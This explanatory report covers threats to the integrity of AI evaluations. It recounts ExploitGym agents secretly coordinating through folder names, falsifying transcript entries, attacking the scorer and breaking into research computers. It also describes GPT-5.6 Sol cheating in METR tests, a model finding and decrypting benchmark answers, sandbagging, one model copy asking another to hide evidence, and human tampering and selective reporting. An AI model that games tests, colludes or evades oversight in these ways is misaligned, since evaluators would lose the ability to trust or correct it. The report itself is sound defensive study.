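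OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the specified way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. On 8 July one agent found that it could leave messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

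Within hours, the models under test had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. Any of them could then produce the correct flag without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. They held back because the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a model would also read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained without breaking in, a check OpenAI had never implemented.

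The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. They worked on replacing the target programs with weaker versions, altering their transcripts and interfering with the scorer. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the information would help the rest. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Finding the answers mattered less to them because many were already sure that their task had none.

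The agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear evidence of such falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All were small and obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. The method did not hide the agents' reasoning or the steps they took to set it up, and it could not remove earlier entries. Agents that had already seen a forged flag looked for ways to erase earlier entries because the scorer might find the flag there, but METR found no case where they succeeded.

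The true share may be somewhat higher than 7%. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search them. The copies missed some falsified entries that the investigators knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misrepresented what it read. Subtle falsification would also be harder to spot. METR thinks a large hidden fraud is unlikely, because it would expect to also find attempts that were more ambitious than the crude tests but still detectable. How the agents would have scored is unknown, because most of the leading ones stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything.

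The agents' mistake about the check kept them from submitting forged flags that would have counted as successes, but it also gave them a reason to attack the transcripts, which investigators would later need as evidence. A developer that announces a transcript check therefore has to run it on a copy that the agents can't reach.

According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that can change the settings can make the record of a test wrong even if the transcript is accurate. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, but the later break-in still casts a little doubt on its evidence, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents could have edited it. METR thinks it unlikely that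 they changed anything important.

### Three scores from the same runs

Testers who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation flags suspicious runs using AI tools, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them and decide the scores. By default, METR counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating affected the result more than the model's honest performance did.

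METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model used its interim submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) in three ways.

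| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve of success rates against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in 80% of its runs on four-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40% of runs, fails in 40% and cheats in 20%. Its success rate on the longer tasks is then 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. A logistic curve through the two points, with time on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 12, 16 or 28 hours, respectively. The last figure is beyond the longest task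 in the example, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR has the same problem in practice, and warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

As with crashed runs, we don't know how often the model would have succeeded if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it never would have, which underestimates a model that could do the task but took a shortcut. On a test of dangerous capabilities, that makes the model look safer than it is. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model always would have succeeded, which can overestimate its ability. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

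METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities. Counting cheating as success rather than failure multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's result by more than twenty, but only roughly doubled the result for GPT-5.4, which METR had measured in April. GPT-5.4's result rose from about 5.7 hours to about 13, according to a second-hand and partly AI-written news report by Smith.

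### Accurate records of unrepresentative behaviour

A model can also mislead its testers without touching the scorer or the transcript. If it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result, its score correctly describes its behaviour in the test but not after release. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see harmful behaviour in 2% of their runs. Rerunning the same test would not reveal the problem, because it would give 2% again.

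Recognising a test can also lead to ordinary cheating. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic describes two cases in which the model searched for a long time without success and began to suspect, without having been told, that the question came from a test. It then identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Anthropic could reconstruct what happened because the model had written down its suspicions.

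Some models may suspect they are being tested without saying so. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at recognising tests or may recognise them without saying so. The trade publication Forkast accepts the second explanation, but counting how often the model voices suspicion can't show which is correct. METR, however, observed a good deal of reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested the same model.

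Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the most worrying way a model can corrupt its own result in tests of dangerous capabilities because, unlike cheating, it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers usually look for it by giving the model a reason to do badly and checking whether its score drops. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out the test's purpose and adjust its behaviour accordingly. In about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring.

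That is evidence that the model tried to game a test, not that it has hidden a dangerous ability. The wrong guesses are only partly comforting, because a model that adapts its behavior to a purpose it has imagined still isn't behaving as it would in normal use. The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, the newer Claude models that called Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise fake may have behaved worse there than they would on a real network.

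METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the cheating, so METR reasoned that it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by one copy of the model to get another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's test could therefore mean either that the model cheats less than its predecessors or that it is better at telling when someone is checking. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish which is true of a model, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

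## How could people tamper with the data, the code or the model tested?

Many people can log in to the scorer, whereas the model under test has to find a way in. The threat model below sets out who might attack a safety evaluation, what they could reach and why they would do it. It covers the people and organisations that handle the evaluation, as well as outside attackers.

| Who | What they could alter | Likely motive | Control that would catch it |
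|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the developer | Answer keys, test settings, recorded scores | Meeting a launch date, protecting a project | A hash published before the test, and a second person who rescores the saved answers |
| The developer as an organisation | The training data, the version it submits for testing | Avoiding restrictions, impressing customers | Secret questions held by outsiders, and a retest of the released model |
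| Insider at the evaluator | Tasks, keys, scoring decisions | A bribe, a grudge, the wish for a striking result | Two-person approval of changes, and a log of who opened which file |
| Outside attacker | Whatever a stolen password or a software bug exposes | Money, free use of models, sabotage | Monitoring, and copies of the results on a separate system |
| Supplier of software or data | Packages that the harness installs, purchased questions, a resold model | Saving money, planting malicious code | Fixed versions with known hashes, and comparison with the official model |

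Benchmark questions have ended up in training data, a company has put a special version of its model on a public leaderboard, resellers have probably swapped models, and attackers have got hold of an evaluator's credentials. None of these is a proven case of someone deliberately altering a safety test result. The employee who edits a key, the bribed evaluator and the poisoned package are hypothetical examples, based on what such people could access.

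Tampering is hardest to guard against when the developer itself decides to mislead. Colleagues may notice if one employee edits a score, but the company controls the model, the training data, the staff and often the machines, so only a safeguard operated by someone outside the company can catch it.

### Changing the answer key

On a multiple-choice test, the scorer compares the model's answers with a file of correct ones. Someone who changes the answers to 10 of 200 questions in that file can move the score by up to 5 percentage points. They can lower it by choosing questions the model answered correctly and marking another option as right, or raise it by choosing questions the model got wrong and marking its answers as right. A model that scored 82% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 80% could drop to 77%.

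Someone would have to see the model's answers first to shift the model's score by the full 5 points. If they instead change 10 keys at random before the test, and each question has four options, a model that would have scored 80% loses about eight correct answers and gains less than one by luck. Its score falls by about 3.7 points, so even random changes tend to make a capable model look weaker than it is.

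If the evaluator publishes a hash of the answer file before the test, in a place the evaluator can't edit later, an auditor can detect any later change to the file. After the test, the auditor receives the file and computes the hash again. If even one key has changed, the two hashes won't match. The auditor also has to rescore the model's saved answers with that file, because the hash can't show which file the scorer used.

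Publishing the hash reveals no answers as long as the evaluator first adds a long random number to the file. Without that number, someone who already knew 195 of the 200 answers could try all 1,024 combinations of the other five and see which one produced the published hash. The evaluator also has to publish the hash before the test, since anyone who alters the file afterwards can compute a new hash to match.

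A hash can show that an answer key is unchanged, but not that it is correct. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would have passed a hash check, because nobody had changed them. An evaluator that corrects an honest mistake needs to publish a new hash and the reason for it, preferably with the score under both versions. Otherwise, the correction will look like tampering. Hashes can also protect the questions. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate, every profile carries a shortened hash of its content.

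### A poisoned package

A harness relies on packages that other people wrote, which in turn rely on others. If a supplier changes one of them, or an attacker takes over the supplier's account, the next installation can add the altered code to the test. That code could report failures as successes, blank out answers or send the tasks to an outside server. A short file might be enough, since a package could install the one that Wang and colleagues used to manipulate a benchmark's testing software.

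Parts of this scenario have occurred separately. Real systems installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded, and changes in outside software accidentally broke tasks in Terminal-Bench. An accidental misconfiguration in a supplier's test environment led to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and deliberate sabotage there might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

The usual defence is pinning, in which the harness lists the exact version and hash of every package and refuses to install anything else. This blocks later changes, but a package that was already malicious when the testers chose it will still pass. Testers can limit the damage by scoring on a separate machine with few packages. They can also include tasks whose correct result they already know and check that the scorer gets those right.

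### Training on the test

A developer can raise its model's score without changing the scoring code by training the model on the test questions. This can also happen by accident, because developers train on large parts of the public web and many benchmarks are on it.

In its review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not that anyone had put them in the training data on purpose.

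Comparing a model's results on old and new questions can also reveal that it saw test questions during training. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming-contest problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. It also cites a case closer to safety testing: the research lab Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" broken hacking exercises by producing memorised answers.

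On a hacking test, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted its model to look safe would gain more from training it on a refusal test. A model trained to refuse every harmful request in the test could score 100% and still comply with other harmful requests.

Outsiders have tried to detect such training statistically, with poor results. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three methods to 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations. One method checks whether the model finds the suspect text more predictable than similar text it has never seen. It worked well when the testers had suitable comparison text, but gave false alarms when the two kinds of text differed too much. Another method generates artificial text for the comparison, but benchmarks are too small to train a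 good generator.

The remaining method, CoDeC, shows the model a few other questions from the same benchmark and checks whether its confidence rises. The examples should help less if the model has already learned the material. In one part of the experiment, the models had trained on half of the datasets, but CoDeC flagged all of them, so it was right half the time. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods can't replace an open record of what went into training.

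### Secret questions and canary strings

A holdout set is a part of the test that the evaluator keeps private. If a model does much better on the public part, it may have trained on the public questions. SecureBio, for example, regularly compares models' scores on its holdout tasks with their scores on the rest.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models scored higher on the public tasks, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. The public tasks may be easier, which would raise the gap for every model. Chance could also produce gaps, since a model that passes 60% of tasks would have scores more than 6 points apart on two equally hard sets of 500 about one time in twenty. Easier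 public tasks wouldn't by themselves explain why OpenAI's average gap is about twice that of the open-source models, but each group contains few models. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to look more closely, not as evidence of contamination.

*GIM* (2026) is a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking. Across 47 model configurations, scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. We would expect such a small gap if the models had seen neither set of questions, but it could also appear if they had seen both.

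Private test questions can leak during the test itself. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning test ARC-AGI and not on the fully held-out set.

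Keeping test questions secret blocks only one of the five routes to contamination that *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes. A model may have trained on the published case reports used to write a private medical test. If a question asks for a prediction, the model may have trained on later news of the outcome. It may also have trained on so many similar problems that a new one requires little reasoning, or it may look up the answer during the run. None of the 41 documents in the paper's audit addressed all five routes, although the two people who classified the documents often disagreed.

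A canary string is a unique code that authors add to a benchmark's files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022. If a model can recite the code, it has almost certainly trained on at least one document that contained it. GPT-4 and two older Claude models have recited the BIG-bench code, as have Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 more recently. However, the document may have been a blog post about the benchmark rather than the benchmark's questions.

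Google filters out benchmark questions by searching for their text rather than for a canary string, so it also catches copies that lack the string. The post's author considers this weaker than filtering by canary, while a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger. Both would prefer using both methods.

A canary string is a unique code placed in a test's files so that developers can filter them out of training data. It can prevent accidental training on the test, but it doesn't stop deliberate cheating. If a model can't recite the string, that is little evidence that it wasn't trained on the questions, because people may have copied them without the string, and a developer that trained on the test deliberately would delete the string first.

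### Testing one model and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its rank on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked version was not the one the public could use. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that it had submitted an experimental version "optimized for conversationality". In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)), LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena changed its rules and announced that it would add the public version to the leaderboard.

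Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was an insider, but he was leaving to found a competing company. LMArena measures which answers people like, so the case shows that a developer has switched models to look good, but not that one has done so in a safety test.

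Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap one version of a model for another between a safety test and release. The version that does best in an audit may be less useful to customers, so the developer has a reason to give auditors and customers different versions. They suggest giving every version a unique identifier that reveals nothing else about it. But if the developer assigns the identifier, outsiders still have to trust that it belongs to the model that is running, unless special hardware can prove it. There can also be legitimate reasons to test a different version. Testers often ask for a helpful-only version, which is fine as long as the report identifies it.

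Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests using the same cars it sold to the public. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Checking that the tested car matched the cars on sale would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

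An AI provider could serve evaluators a different model from the one its customers usually get. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that compares incoming requests with known benchmark questions and sends the matches to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. An evaluator can make this harder by using new questions that resemble ordinary requests.

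### Detecting a swap through an interface

Most research on model substitution concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and provide a cheap one, and customers see only the text it produces. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They examined three of these resellers and tested 24 of the models on sale. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version.

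Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical test through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. On safety tests, the resold models sometimes looked less harmful than the official ones and sometimes nearly twice as harmful. A researcher who used such a service could therefore unknowingly publish a wrong safety result. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether the resellers meant to deceive. Fingerprints also can't prove which model answered.

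Fingerprints work best when the models differ a lot. Cai and colleagues report that classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. But classifiers trained to distinguish models from compressed copies of themselves, which are cheaper to run, stayed around 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, since a provider can instruct it to give any name.

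A provider may also replace only some of the answers with another model's. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by calculating how improbable each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, so the method adjusts for that shared shift and counts the answers that still look unusual. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% for every ordinary honest provider. In one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method detected nothing even with 400 requests. It also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

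For models that work as agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in a set of prepared situations. It detected that the models differed in all 630 pairs tested. None of these models had been disguised, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch someone who deliberately disguised one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, could imitate another model's fingerprint.

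Fingerprints can change without deliberate imitation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer the first four turns of a conversation and then let a DeepSeek model continue it. DeepSeek picked up Sonnet's style, and a classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek fell from 97% to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

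Tian also tested models by asking them for random numbers. This detected every substitute but caused false alarms, because a long conversation changes which numbers a genuine model gives. The test wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma, an open model, in all of them. To reduce these errors, Tian sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the reply being tested among the official ones. A genuine reply is equally likely to land anywhere in that ranking, but a substitute's tends to land near the bottom. After four turns, this method detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations with the genuine model. The comparison replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

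All these methods need a genuine model for comparison. An auditor who suspects a reseller can get one from the developer, but an auditor who suspects the developer has only the answers saved from earlier tests. A mismatch would not prove much, because safeguards and instructions that the developer added before release also change a model's answers.

### Break-ins at an evaluator

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had largely written the app, and a bug in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that gives access to a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on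 public models. The misuse was easy to miss because the developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill, and because METR was used to heavy traffic and error messages from its own tests.

In May, attackers who appeared to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a read-only query service through its transcript website. The service was supposed to return only public data, but a bug made it possible to read unpublished evaluation data. The database it queried also contained some sensitive model output that METR had included by mistake.

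METR briefly took the service down after a warning about the attackers, then restored it without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

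Both incidents involved the theft, or possible theft, of access and data. Since the query service was read-only, an attacker could have used it to copy data but not to change a score. Stealing test questions would not affect past results, but it would make future ones less reliable because the questions could end up in training data. Changing a stored score makes a past result false, even if the attacker takes nothing. A hash can reveal an altered file but not a copied one, because copying doesn't change the file. To find out whether someone has read the questions, an evaluator needs a log of who opened them. The agents that broke into OpenAI's research computers in July did both kinds of damage.

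## How can selective reporting mislead when every number is true?

A developer can run many tests and publish only the results it likes, which gives a false impression of the model without altering any score. Every hash would match, and anyone who repeated the published test would get much the same number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from medicine, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

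### The choices behind a published number

Testers must first decide which version of a model to test, and with which safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its filters for hazardous biological requests so that the testers could see more of what the model knew. With the filters on, the model would probably have scored lower, and that score would also have been accurate. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting results only from safeguarded models makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got around the safeguards.

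The version of a test can also affect whether a new model looks more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3 used a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no more capable. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest that the easier version may not have been able to detect the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

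Allowing a model more attempts can raise a good score to a nearly perfect one. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI published both figures, but a developer that published only the first would understate what an attacker who tries several times could get from the model.

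Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and may have matched the experts on the other three, although one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, which makes the model look better by comparison. The added scores turned a chart of steady progress into one showing that the model had reached expert level on some tests. A developer that picks its danger threshold after seeing the score has even more freedom, since it can set the threshold just above the result.

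Finally, a developer can leave a result out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about testing a leading model for dangerous capabilities. Five mentioned no tests of whether the model could do AI research on its own, and three mentioned no hacking tests. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but didn't describe the method or scope. Readers can't tell whether an unmentioned test was never run or went badly. A developer can also remove results by redacting an outside evaluator's report.

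### Picking one run out of ten

Suppose a model's true score on a danger test is 81%, and the threshold for concern is 80%. Each run typically misses the true score by about 2 percentage points, its standard error. A 400-question test has roughly this error if the model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. The developer runs the test ten times and publishes one result.

If it picks the run at random, the published score will be right on average. If it picks the highest, the score will be about 3.1 points too high on average, and if it picks the lowest, about 3.1 points too low. To get this figure, write each result as μ + σ*Z*, where μ is the true score, σ is the standard error and *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve. The expected best of *n* results is then μ + σ*m*, where

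*m* = ∫ *z* · *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*n*−1) d*z*

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under it that lies below *z*. For *z* to be the highest value, one of the *n* results must equal *z* and the other *n* − 1 must be below it. For ten results, *m* is about 1.54, and 1.54 × 2 points is about 3.1 points. The lowest result is, on average, as far below the mean as the highest is above it.

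| Runs | Expected highest | Expected lowest | Chance that at least one falls below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 31% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 79.9% | 52% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 78.7% | 84% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 77.9% | 98% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 77.3% | 99.9% |

A developer advertising its model would favour the highest score, but on a danger test it might favour the lowest to avoid restrictions. If it ran the test ten times, it would almost certainly have a reassuring result to publish. Adding a margin of error would not fully solve the problem, because a 95% confidence interval around the lowest of ten results contains the true score only about 78% of the time.

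The same bias can arise without anyone intending to deceive. A careful tester might accept a score below 80% but treat a higher one as suspicious, rerun the test once and keep the second result. The model would then end up below 80% in 52% of cases, compared with 31% if the tester always accepted the first result.

The calculation assumes that the ten results differ only by chance. If they come from ten scaffolds or checkpoints, some of the difference will be real, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores will usually be wider. The average is the best estimate for ten runs of one setup, with a standard error of 0.6 points. It is of little use when a test of dangerous capabilities covers ten different scaffolds, since an attacker would use the best one.

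### Twenty-seven versions of one model

The best-documented dispute about picking from many results concerns LMArena, the leaderboard on which Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of 2 million head-to-head comparisons covering 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10, and university labs none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

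To see how much a developer could gain by reporting only its best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

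Arena, the organisation behind LMArena, replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as people cast new votes on the released model. It also denied favouritism, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed.

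Arena is right that the identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain, but a developer that may choose between them can benefit from chance. Both margins of error were about 20 points each way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. The same formula gives Arena's 11 points for the best of 50 identical models with a standard error of about 5 points. The two sides' results are therefore compatible, and the size of the gain depends mostly on how many votes each variant received.

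Simulations by Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of how much a developer gains by testing several variants and reporting only the best. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

New votes correct only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If LMArena's voters really prefer one of the 27 variants, its lead will last. Arena considers this a benefit, because the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model. The same process could do harm on a safety test, because a developer that tries 27 checkpoints on one set of harmful requests may find one that refuses those requests unusually well but refuses other requests no better than average. Rerunning the test would confirm the high score, and only new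 requests would expose the weakness. McCaslin and colleagues cite the LMArena study as a warning of what might happen in safety testing, not as evidence that it already has.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Its table listed this score alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, gives Astra's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

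| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score far more than the choice of reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness, which is still a huge improvement. The technology news site admits that it had published the mismatched figures without a caveat. It adds that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, so the 30.2% in OpenAI's table did not measure what Opus could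 do with better support.

OpenAI disclosed part of this in a footnote, saying that it had run Astra in its own harness with two settings changed to better match real use, but not that Sol's score came from another harness. OpenAI had a reasonable case for using the Provider Adapter, because any customer can use the same features. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as a measure of how models compare under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. It now reports both scores. The second measure usually matters more on a test of dangerous capabilities, where a developer that reported only the Standard score would make Astra look much less capable than it is.

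OpenAI's post also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". An earlier draft, which the company had sent to journalists, gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. That figure matches Astra's result at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, and the later figure of 99.9% matches its result at high effort. The increase may therefore come from picking the best of six results. When a test measures dangerous capabilities, reporting the maximum is the cautious choice. It is less clear how the rule applies to the alignment tests in the same post, where a lower score is better.

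Other figures changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post with the version then online. On a test of false statements, Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, but both later returned to their original values. On a hard mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and returned to 87.8% in a later version of the post. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test.

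OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect the models people can use. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised and said that the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading usually keep changing in the final days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They noted that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that higher scores help its marketing.

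The defence makes some of the changes plausible, but it can't explain a 37-point difference between harnesses. The false-statement rates fell by similar amounts for both models and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a change in procedure than chance. Readers could not check because, according to Reuel and Hardy, the system card did not even give the number of questions. A rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 0.9 points with 500 questions and 0.3 points with 5,000. If Chen is right about the final days before a launch, a danger test finished two weeks earlier may apply to a setup that the developer never released.

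### What STREAM asks for

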